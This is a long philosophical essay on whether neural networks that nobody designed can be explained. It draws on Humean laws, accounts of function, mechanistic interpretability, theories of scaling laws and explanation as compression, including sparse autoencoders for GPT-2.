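According to a third view, the best system account, the world is fundamentally a collection of particular facts about what is where and when, and the laws of nature are generalisations in the best summary of those facts. The laws need no lawgiver and do not govern what happens. Philosophers call the collection of facts the Humean mosaic, after David Hume, who held that we never observe anything in nature forcing anything else to happen. John Stuart Mill proposed the view in 1843, Frank Ramsey took it up in 1928, and David Lewis gave it its best-known form.

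The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "best" by two competing virtues. A system of true statements is strong if a lot follows from it, and simple if it takes little to state. Anyone can get strength by listing every truth, or simplicity by stating only that 2 + 2 = 4. The laws belong to the true systems that best combine the two.

Suppose the network trained on addition modulo 113 gets all but three of the 12,769 pairs right. A list of every answer is as strong as possible, but very long. "Every answer is a number from 0 to 112" is short, but leaves 113 possibilities for each pair. "The answer is the remainder, except for these three pairs" takes a couple of lines and determines 12,766 answers. Adding the three wrong answers would lengthen it slightly and determine the rest. Most people would probably think either version of this rule better than the list. Dropping the exceptions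 would make the rule simpler but false, and Lewis considers only true systems. If the network got 4,000 pairs wrong in no discernible pattern, the exceptions would take up most of the summary, and its advantage over the list would be much smaller.

Critics of the account complain that simplicity, strength and the balance between them seem to depend on people's abilities and interests, so what counts as a law would partly depend on us. This seems less worrying for a summary of one network's behaviour than for the laws of physics, because people make such a summary for their own use.

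On the best system account, nobody and nothing laid down the laws of nature. Together with the first premise, this would mean that physics has only patterns that fit. Some people accept a similar conclusion. IAI's *The laws of nature explain very little* quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who called it an "illusion" that the laws of nature explain natural phenomena. But this conclusion would not set networks apart, because if Newton's laws merely fit the orbits of planets, the lack of a designer makes networks no harder to explain than planets.

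### Whether a summary can explain its own facts

The best system account faces a circularity objection that matters for networks. A summary is true because of the facts it summarises. If the law that all heated iron expands is just part of a summary, it is true partly because a particular piece of heated iron expanded, so it seems circular to use the law to explain why that piece expanded. Armstrong and Maudlin both raised this objection. Lange (2023) quotes Maudlin as saying that the laws are what they are because of the mosaic of particular facts, so one cannot appeal to them to explain the mosaic's particular features.

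Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that the objection confuses two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation of a fact gives the more basic fact that makes it so. A scientific explanation typically shows why an event occurred by citing earlier events and laws. The mosaic metaphysically explains why something is a law, while the law scientifically explains parts of the mosaic. As Miller describes this defence in *Humean Scientific Explanation*, people can explain the mosaic's features scientifically even if nothing deeper explains the mosaic metaphysically.

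In *Grounding, scientific explanation and Humean Laws*, Lange accepts the distinction for the sake of argument and tries to restore the circle with a "transitivity principle", on which if E scientifically explains F, and D grounds E, then D scientifically explains F. The principle is plausible in the case of a balloon that expands because the pressure inside it is greater than the pressure outside. Molecules striking the balloon's wall make up the pressure inside, so their impacts also explain why it expands. But the principle also implies that the expansion of one piece of heated iron helps to explain itself, because that expansion helps to ground the law about heated iron, and the law explains the expansion.

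Michael Hicks and Peter van Elswyk replied in 2015 that the principle has counterexamples, in which D helps to ground E and E explains F, but F would still have happened without D. A single molecule's impact on the balloon, for example, is part of the pressure, but the balloon would have expanded without it, so it seems odd to say that the impact helps explain the expansion. One weakness of this reply is that the pressure would also have been high enough without that molecule. Hicks and van Elswyk therefore have to say why scientific explanation requires F to depend on D in this way, while grounding does not require E to depend on D. Lange later revised his principle to account for what an explanation contrasts its target with.

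Duguid (2021), in *Lawful Humean explanations are not circular*, thinks that Loewer's distinction only changes the problem but points to a solution. On his proposal, Humean laws explain a case by placing it in a wider pattern, and explanations of this sort need not obey Lange's principle. For example, a stone's fall becomes less puzzling once we see that it fits a pattern that includes the Moon and the tides. The stone helps to make up the pattern, but it doesn't explain itself, because the rest of the pattern makes its fall intelligible. Whether this is enough depends on how much one wants from an explanation, since a pattern doesn't show what made the stone fall.

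### Weights and outputs

Foster, Armstrong and Lewis were writing about the universe, so their views need some adjustment before they apply to a network. A network runs on a machine that already obeys the laws of physics, whatever those are. A fully known set of numbers also determines what the network does with each input, and the universe may have no equivalent.

Nanda and colleagues fixed the right answers for the addition network by choosing modular addition as the task, but they did not tell the network to use rotations. People can label the training data for a network that recognises cats without stating any rule for assigning the labels. So the second premise is usually true if it is about the procedure inside the network, but it can be false if it is about the task.

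The weights also govern what the network does in a fairly literal sense, because a computer reads each weight from memory and multiplies by it. Cartwright's puzzle about how abstract relations could affect concrete things therefore doesn't arise. Weights are less general than laws of nature, since they belong to one network and its copies. The idea of powers, which Cartwright and Swinburne both use, may fit better than the idea of laws. A network has the power to return remainders because of its weights, whether or not anyone intended it to, and it exercises that power when someone enters two numbers.

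The best system account is more complicated, because there are two sets of facts we might summarise. Suppose we summarise the outputs as "this network returns the remainder". Part of what makes this summary true is that the network outputs 2 when given 110 and 5. If we then use the summary to explain that output, the circularity objection applies, and we would need Loewer's defence or something like it.

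The weights don't have this problem, because they are in place before anyone enters 110 and 5 and would be the same if nobody ever did. If the pair was in the training data, its correct answer helped shape the weights, but the output the network gives today did not. Suppose the weights make the network turn numbers into rotations. They then ground the fact that it uses rotations, and that fact explains why it answers 2. By Lange's principle, the weights also explain why it answers 2, which is true and not circular.

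The same distinction applies to claims about a network's insides. Suppose a researcher records a unit's activity for all 12,769 pairs and finds that it is active whenever the answer is even. If the researcher uses this pattern to explain why the unit is active for 110 and 5, the same objection applies, because that pair is one of those recorded. If the researcher instead shows how the incoming weights make the unit respond to even answers, the explanation doesn't include the fact it is meant to explain.

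The
 statement "the network uses rotations" is a description that fits the weights, but it can also explain the outputs. Similarly, a description of the depths of a key's three notches explains why the key opens the lock, because the notches lift the pins. The description of the network explains its outputs if the features it picks out produce them, which researchers can test by changing the weights.

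### Reverse engineering without an engineer

Nanda and colleagues describe their aim as reverse engineering, which ordinarily means taking a finished product apart to work out how its makers designed it. The term can be applied to networks without implying a designer, just as biologists can ask what the heart is for without believing that anyone designed it. Several philosophers have tried to say what such questions mean.

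Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have them because they pump blood, so only pumping is their function. Similarly, the part of a network that turns numbers into rotations would have that function if training produced the part because the rotations lowered the loss.

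Wright's definition counts some odd effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose hose leaks gas. The gas knocks the scientist out, so nobody repairs the leak and it persists. On Wright's definition, knocking out the scientist would be the leak's function. Similarly, if the incoming sum of a unit in a network is negative for every training example, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The unit stays as it is because it outputs zero, but it would be strange to call outputting zero its function.

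Ruth Millikan's 1984 account ties functions more closely to history. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what its ancestors did that helps to explain why they were copied. This suits hearts better than networks, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and does not breed a population. On this account, a part's function can depend on its history even when the explanation of how it works does not. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the addition network, the result would add just as well, and the explanation of how it gets from 110 and 5 to 2 would be the same, but its parts would have no proper functions.

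In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, such as the capacity to add, regardless of how the part came to be there. On this account, someone can reverse engineer a network without assuming it had a designer or knowing how it was trained.

Daniel Dennett's design stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing anything about its insides. Dennett applied the stance to organisms too, because he thought natural selection produces designs without a designer. The stance is also useful for neural networks. If we assume that a network is for adding, we can predict its right answers, but to find out why it gets three pairs of numbers wrong, we have to look at how it works. The design stance alone therefore gives something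 closer to fit than to explanation.

Biologists, then, reverse engineer things that nobody engineered, and they can say what they are recovering. Of the accounts above, Cummins's applies most easily to networks. The second premise may be true in the sense that nobody wrote a network's procedure, but it doesn't follow that there is no procedure to find.

### Networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose that complex networks should be studied as biologists study organisms, rather than only as technical artefacts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a related view, calling interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the methods of natural science to objects that people made and whose formal properties they already know.

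Kästner and Crook think that much research on explaining AI proceeds by divide and conquer, with separate tools for separate questions and none that shows how the whole system works. They illustrate this with CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map might highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

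Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit in it that detects curves. The circuit spans five early layers, has about 50,000 parameters, and formed during training without programmers specifying it. The researchers first generated images that strongly activate each unit and used them to sort the units into families, such as those for lines and curves. They then followed the connections back from the curve units towards the input and found that early units detect simple oriented patterns, later units combine these into lines and rough curves, and still later units combine those into curves.

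The units might have been detecting particular curved objects, so the researchers also tested them with artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour or fill. Finally, one of the researchers built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights to carry out the procedure the team had described. It responded to the same images very much as the original did.

This last experiment is awkward for the no-designer argument. A person set the rules of the handmade circuit, so by the first premise its behaviour has an explanation. The trained circuit seems to work the same way, and the only obvious difference is that nobody designed it. It would be odd if the same description explained one circuit and merely fitted the other. A sceptic can correctly reply that similar responses don't prove similar workings. Kästner and Crook regard the test as severe, meaning that a wrong hypothesis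 would probably have failed it, but how severe it was depends on how many other procedures would have given such similar responses. The researchers also based the handmade circuit on what they had seen in the trained circuit's weights, so the evidence doesn't come from the responses alone.

The example also falls short of what Kästner and Crook want. They ask for explanations of whole systems, and this one covers curve detection in the first layers of an image classifier. They consider several reasons to doubt that the approach can go much further:

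- Large networks may be too complex. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur many times, and need not check every parameter.
- People may lack the concepts to describe what a network does. They reply that scientists often invent concepts when they need them.
- Neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work, so the comparison with biology may not be encouraging. They reply that researchers can inspect and experiment on a network far more freely than on a brain.
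- A network may not divide into parts with separate roles. They grant that its functions may not match single units or layers, and say that how far it divides is an empirical question.

They also grant that the work is expensive, may not keep up with new systems, and will not precisely predict everything a system does in society. The largest concession is that if some networks hardly divide into parts, Kästner and Crook's method will not explain much about them. The cause would be how those networks are organised rather than the absence of a designer, since an engineer could in principle design a network just as tangled.

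### Emergent orders

Dean Ball is more pessimistic, and his reasons are closer to the no-designer argument. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he describes networks as emergent orders, the results of human action but not of human design. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it mainly for markets, and extends it to crystals, evolution and brains. Ball argues that such orders come from searching a vast number of possibilities for whatever works, without a coherent plan, and that they are almost always inscrutable. He expects limits to how far people can explain any neural network, even one much simpler than today's. He says researchers can measure everything inside a network exactly, so these limits don't come from a lack of information.

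Ball's own examples cast doubt on the step from "undesigned" to "inscrutable". They include crystals, and chemists can explain why table salt forms cubes by how its ions pack together. The order in the addition network is also undesigned, and people can follow the rotations it uses. Ball could answer that he denies only that explanations will ever be complete. But people rarely have complete explanations of designed systems either, and a large program written by many people may behave in ways that none of them can explain.

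Ball has other reasons that don't depend on the absence of a designer. He cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that there may be no shortcut for predicting some processes. He also quotes Olah's suggestion that many features in a network may be so rare that researchers can't detect them. That would limit what researchers can observe, but a feature too rare to find could still have an ordinary explanation.

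Ball does expect networks to become "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable" with careful engineering. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, he told a reader that interpretability will take us a long way, perhaps as far as we need. So he thinks people may learn to predict networks well while parts of them never make sense to us. That could be true of some networks, but only because their workings are too complicated for people to follow, and the lack of a designer does not make them that complicated.

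## Training as the cause of learned regularities

People choose a neural network's training data, its architecture (the layout of layers and connections) and its optimiser (gradient descent or a variant of it), but nobody writes the procedure it learns. These choices, together with the random starting weights, produce the trained network, so they may explain the procedure as a designer's intentions would if someone had written it.

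### The code and the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that, for now, people understand networks best through the rules by which they learn. A program that trains a network to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand such programs in ordinary courses. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

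Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules like this for Go, and they think most knowledge of the world is hard to compress too. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but could not derive these facts from a general principle. A network that recognises many kinds of object has to store a lot of information like this, so they doubt that a short description of the network could be good enough to perform the same task. Researchers had found it hard to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

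Lillicrap and Kording divide the account of a network into principles, which fit into a few equations, and data, which they think nobody could take in as a whole. But the principles explain little without the data. The same code can produce a network that generalises or one that memorises, depending on whether the labels in its data are real or random. The addition network's data is easy to grasp, because "30% of the sums modulo 113" describes it almost completely. For an image classifier, someone could understand every line of the code and still have little idea why the trained network does what it does.

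They also hedge their claim about weights, allowing that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network without training it. People have written a small part of one network this way, the handmade curve detector modelled on InceptionV1. Curves are much simpler than balloons, though, so this example doesn't show whether the method would work for more complex objects.

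### What a training history explains

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class can read that well, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can. Sober thought natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of animals with some trait, but not why an individual animal has it. Some philosophers dispute this, because selection in one generation affects which new variants can arise in later ones.

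Engineers who train twenty networks and keep the one with the best test score are selecting in Sober's sense. This selection explains why the network they kept has a good score, but not how that network came to be good. Gradient descent changes a single network step by step, so it is more like teaching a child than admitting her to a class. A training history can therefore explain why this particular network adds. But we can't learn from a record of training how the network gets from 110 and 5 to 2, just as we couldn't learn from a complete record of a child's reading lessons how she recognises a word.

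Training histories are good explanations of the differences between networks trained in different ways. For example, a network returns remainders modulo 113 and not modulo 114 because of the data it was trained on. Training only on even numbers also helps to explain why Gary Marcus's network failed on odd ones.

Explanations based on the training data are less helpful when several procedures fit the same data. To explain why the addition network learned rotations rather than a table, for example, one also has to cite a property of the architecture and optimiser, such as a bias towards simple functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists the exact nature of that bias among its open problems.

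A complete training history has the same weakness as the list of every weight. It lets us deduce the result, since anyone with the code, the data and the random starting weights could in principle rerun the training and get the same network, but it doesn't show which parts of the history mattered or what procedure the training produced.

Biology has a similar division of labour between evolution and physiology. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* expresses the hope that a theory of training will explain circuits as evolution explains organs, and quotes the saying that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". Still, physiologists can discover what an organ does without knowing how it evolved. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body more than two centuries before Charles Darwin published his theory.

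### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity of training concerns whole families of networks. When people train larger and larger networks of one type on plentiful data, the loss L falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

As a network's number of parameters N grows, its loss falls roughly in proportion to N^−α. If the data contain randomness that no network could predict, the loss falls towards a fixed value instead of zero. Researchers call such relationships neural scaling laws, and similar ones hold for the amount of data and computation. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) cites exponents α of about 0.076 for language models and 0.5 for image classification. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% with the first exponent and about 29% with the second.

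The pattern for language models held across networks that differed in size by a factor of at least 100,000. Engineers can use it to forecast a network's loss before training it. But the formula doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law, or why the exponent is 0.076.

Sharma and Kaplan derive the law from the geometry of the data. A small image may consist of 784 numbers, but pictures of cats don't vary in 784 independent ways. If the features relevant to a task vary in only d independent ways, the network has to approximate a function on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold.

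1. Imagine that the network cuts the surface into about N small regions, one per parameter. If each region has width s, then N is about s^(−d), so s is about N^(−1/d). On a two-dimensional surface, for example, halving the width takes four times as many regions.
2. With the usual activation function, the network fits its target with flat pieces, each of which can match a smooth curve over a region of width s with an error proportional to s².
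3. The usual measures of loss grow with the square of this error, so the loss is proportional to s⁴.
4. Substituting N^(−1/d) for s gives L ∝ N^(−4/d), so α is about 4/d.

If the exponent α equals 4/d, it is 0.5 for a dimension of 8 and about 0.075 for a dimension of 53. But 4/d should be a lower bound, because some functions have a special structure that makes them easier to approximate.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the argument to the number of training examples. With more examples, the nearest one to any new input gets closer, at a rate that again depends on d. They also predict that in some conditions the exponent will be 1 whatever the data, for instance when a network of fixed size gets more examples and the loss approaches its final value. Their experiments agreed closely with this prediction, but they note that people usually train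 networks in conditions closer to those where the exponent depends on the data.

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate a randomly weighted "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 active inputs. They measured α from the students' losses and, separately, measured d from the distances between neighbouring patterns of activity inside the students. As predicted, 4/α was close to d. In another test, they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. The measured d was about the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but α matched the larger dimension alone. They had predicted this too, because a student can learn the two parts separately, and they could not have done so just by extending a curve through earlier losses.

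The results for real data are weaker. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement for small classifiers on one set of images, but Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. Bahri and colleagues also found that merging one dataset's 100 classes into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to another dataset's images changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on their labels.

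For language models, the measured exponent α implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90. Their result is consistent with α being at least 4/d, but any dimension above 53 would be, so it is poor evidence for the theory. They suggest several possible reasons for the mismatch and say they don't know which is right. Within a single passage of text, they measured a dimension of only about 7, so language may not have a single dimension that a theory could use.

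### A rival derivation from skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula without a manifold. It assumes that prediction requires many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the k-th most used skill is needed in a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

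A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on examples that need later ones. Its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of those later skills, which falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's total number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). When α is 1, for example, the tenth skill comes up a hundredth as often as the first, and doubling the size of a network roughly halves the remaining loss. On this theory, the smooth curve is an average over many sudden improvements.

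Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular places in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. Some tasks appeared far more often than others. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Learning separate skills in this way can therefore produce a scaling law, though Michaud and colleagues had built the skills and their frequencies into the data.

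Michaud and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. The six smallest models they tested followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit it well. The loss on some words dropped suddenly at a particular model size, while on most words it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most words takes many skills. They may be right, but if a word can depend on any number of skills, almost any curve for that word would fit the theory.

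### Evidence that could separate the theories

Because the manifold theory and the skills theory both lead to power laws, finding more power laws doesn't favour either. They differ on how the exponent for data relates to the exponent for parameters. The two should be about equal under the manifold theory. For the skills theory, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, which makes the data exponent α/(α + 1), always smaller than the parameter exponent α. Sharma and Kaplan report that the data exponent is slightly larger than the parameter exponent in almost all the published measurements. Neither theory fits this result well, and the skills theory fits it worse.

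Defenders of the skills theory can change its assumptions about how networks learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another, makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results. But when the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k, both the original theory and the Domino model wrongly imply that performance doesn't improve as a power law with network size.

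In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let skills depend on one another. A network that has to compute x⁸, for instance, may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times. They estimate that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty given what the network has already learned, and inversely proportional to how often examples require it.

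They then changed how often certain tasks came up in training. When tasks that built on simpler ones were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the tasks that built on others were five times as common, networks learned most of them directly. This is good causal evidence about the order of learning, at least in artificial tasks. Their derivation of scaling laws is less impressive, because it assumes a relation between the number of skills and their frequency that implies the power law almost immediately. They would still need to explain why language has that relation, and why its exponent is about 0.076.

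Other recent work uses the theories without testing them against each other. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits a data exponent of 0.54 and infers from it that the chemical data have a dimension of at least about 7.4. Because the dimension is calculated from the exponent, comparing the two can't test the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adopts the skills theory for cases where text is scarce, on the grounds that training on the same text again doesn't supply new rare skills.

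*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the causes of scaling laws "poorly understood" and counted at least three distinct explanations for one type of scaling law. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) found it still unclear how the theories apply to large language models. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reported that no theory could reliably predict scaling-law exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. It also raised the possibility that the exponents depend partly on the optimiser.

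Scaling laws fit very well, and they may have an explanation even though researchers haven't agreed on one. In the teacher experiments, changing the number of inputs changed the exponent as the manifold theory predicts, which is what we would expect if the manifold's dimension explains the exponent there. Networks trained on other data might follow power laws for other reasons.

### A mechanics of learning

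*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* takes the regularity of scaling laws as a sign that someone will find a simple explanation. Kepler, Robert Boyle and Georg Ohm all found patterns in measurements that physicists explained only later, and engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. These precedents are encouraging, but they include only successes. The Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun also fitted well and predicted Uranus, but it failed badly for Neptune.

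The paper has five kinds of evidence that a mechanics of learning is emerging:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. If one removes the function σ from every layer, for instance, training learns the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width approaches infinity, much as the ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many particles.
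- Simple laws, including scaling laws, relate coarse measurements such as loss and size.
- Theorists can separate the effects of settings that engineers used to tune by trial and error. With the right adjustments, the best step size for a narrow network also works for a much wider one.
- Different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

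One of its examples comes closer to an explanation than scaling laws do. Near a low point of the loss, the loss in one direction is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the low point and a is the curvature. A gradient step of size η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the low point than the last. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when they trained networks on all the data at once, the greatest curvature rose during training and then stayed near 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. Later work found that overshooting moves the weights towards places with lower curvature, which keeps the overshoots from growing without limit. This explains where the curvature settles and how that value depends on the step size. The initial rise in curvature is still unexplained for realistic networks.

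Lillicrap and Kording distrust comparisons with gases because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If the units in a neural network resemble brain cells in this way, there is good reason to doubt that averages will reveal how the network recognises a balloon. This is a weaker objection to a theory of average loss, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concedes that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. The deeper disagreement is about data, since Lillicrap and Kording think the world is too complicated to summarise, while the paper expresses the hope that a small set of statistics captures most of what networks learn from. Being able to calculate an exponent from measurements of a text collection, before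 training any network on it, would be strong evidence for that hope.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks among the few deep learning frameworks that predict far beyond the conditions in which they were developed. He contrasts the rest with the theory of gravity, which covers the Moon as well as objects on Earth. Existing theory often can't predict when a network will generalise or remain reliable, and researchers have no dependable general way to tell whether an input is too different from the training data.

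The optimism about learning mechanics is compatible with Nguyen's complaint, because scaling laws usually describe average loss on inputs like those in training. If the makers of the melanoma network had collected ten times as many photographs, again mostly of white skin, a scaling law might have accurately predicted the improvement in its test score, but not how the network would do on darker skin.

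A lack of training photographs of people with darker skin is a plausible reason for the network's failure. Nguyen warns that several plausible explanations may account for the same behaviour, and that people often propose them after the fact. The network's makers could test this explanation by training a new network on the same number of photographs with a wider range of skin tones. If the new network were just as unreliable on darker skin, the lack of such photographs could not be the whole explanation.

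## Simplicity: when a shorter description explains

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, people usually prefer the simplest, perhaps because simple explanations are easier to use. Some philosophers and scientists go further and hold that explaining something means compressing it into a short description from which one can recover the details. If they are right, one could measure how well someone has explained a network by counting bits.

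### Patterns and bits

Daniel Dennett used this idea in a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", to distinguish real patterns from imagined ones. One can always describe a grid of black and white dots by listing the colour of every dot, at one bit per dot. Dennett held that the grid contains a real pattern if it has a description shorter than this list, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples was a set of black and white stripes in which a computer had changed some dots at random. If it changed only a few, "stripes, except for these dots" is much shorter than the list, but with enough changes the stripes disappear and no other description is shorter than the list.

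The network that adds modulo 113 shows how large the saving can be. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so recording it takes log₂(113) bits, or about 6.8. The full table has 12,769 answers, so it takes about 87,000 bits. In a common programming language, the rule is (a+b)%113, where % means "take the remainder". Its nine characters take 72 bits at eight bits per character. The rule gives the same answers as the table and is about 1,200 times shorter.

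Most rules have exceptions, so statisticians use a two-part description length, L(H) + L(D|H). The first part is the number of bits needed to state the rule H, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes on the data D. Suppose the network gets three pairs wrong. Identifying each pair takes about 13.6 bits and giving the network's answer takes 6.8, so the three exceptions add about 61 bits, bringing the total to 133. If the network got 4,000 pairs wrong in no discernible pattern, listing them this way would take about 82,000 bits, nearly as many as the table, although a more efficient code would roughly halve that number.

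The minimum description length principle favors the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the rule and then encode the data using it. Like the best system account of laws, it balances simplicity against how much the rule implies, but it measures both in bits, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give simplicity.

Dennett noticed that two people could describe the same grid, one with a simple pattern and many exceptions, the other with a complicated pattern and few exceptions. He thought there might be no further fact about who was right. That view is harder to accept for a neural network, because there is a further fact about what its weights do.

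### The zip file

One objection to treating explanation as compression is that ordinary programs compress files without explaining anything. Suppose someone saves the 12,769 answers row by row and zips the file. Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so the program can store a typical row as an instruction to copy the 112 numbers starting 112 places back, followed by one new number. The zip file is much shorter than the table and restores every answer. But someone with only the zip file would have to unpack it to find the network's answer for 110 and 5, and might not realise that the numbers had anything to do with addition.

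For addition, the shorter description is also the better explanation, since the nine-character rule is shorter than the zip file and explains more. For a complicated function, though, the shortest program might rely on tricks that make it even harder to read than a zip file.

A better reply is that people must be able to use the compression. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call compression and comprehension closely linked, citing the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019, roughly, that people understand something better the more useful information they can generate from a short and accurate representation of it. By this standard, the rule does much better than the zip file. Wilkenfeld's proposal keeps the idea that to explain is to compress, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on the person, as de Regt's account of intelligibility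 does.

The zip file has a second defect, which would remain even if its readers were better at understanding it. It compresses only the network's outputs, so it would be the same whether the network used a lookup table or rotations. If we want compression to explain how a network works, we have to compress a description of its internals.

### Entities, bits and programs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Conciseness is the explanation's description length in bits, using an agreed code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

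These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one person says that the addition network contains a lookup table, and another says that it contains several rotations, a step that combines them and a step that converts the result into scores. The first explanation has fewer entities, but writing out its one entity takes 87,000 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that counting entities treats very complex things and very simple ones alike.

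Description length and Kolmogorov complexity can also disagree. For a table filled with numbers taken from the digits of π, a code that uses 6.8 bits per entry would still need 87,000 bits, although a short program can compute the digits. Kolmogorov complexity is the more general measure, but no program can calculate it for every function. Finding a program that computes a function proves that the function's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's length, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found one.

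The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of its complexity, though engineers sometimes use it as one. A large network can compute a simple function, just as a long program can. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one able to fit the data.

### Features chosen by description length

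The choice of measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, a main tool of mechanistic interpretability. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers in each layer. Researchers usually can't attach a clear meaning to any one of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder determines the features and their strengths, and its decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary entries to approximately rebuild the list.

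Researchers normally train these tools to use as few features at a time as possible, hoping this makes the result easier to understand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. They imagine sending a layer's activity to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If n of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about n(B + log₂ D) bits.

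One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength to 7 bits takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the original 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, although the comparison favours it a little because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the original activations.

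These figures don't include the size of the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 entries of 768 numbers take about 134 million bits, so the dictionary saves more bits than it takes to store after roughly 34,000 tokens. The dictionary of passages would have more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries and could never save as many bits as it takes to store. It is a lookup table, but it would score as the best possible explanation on a measure that counts only active features.

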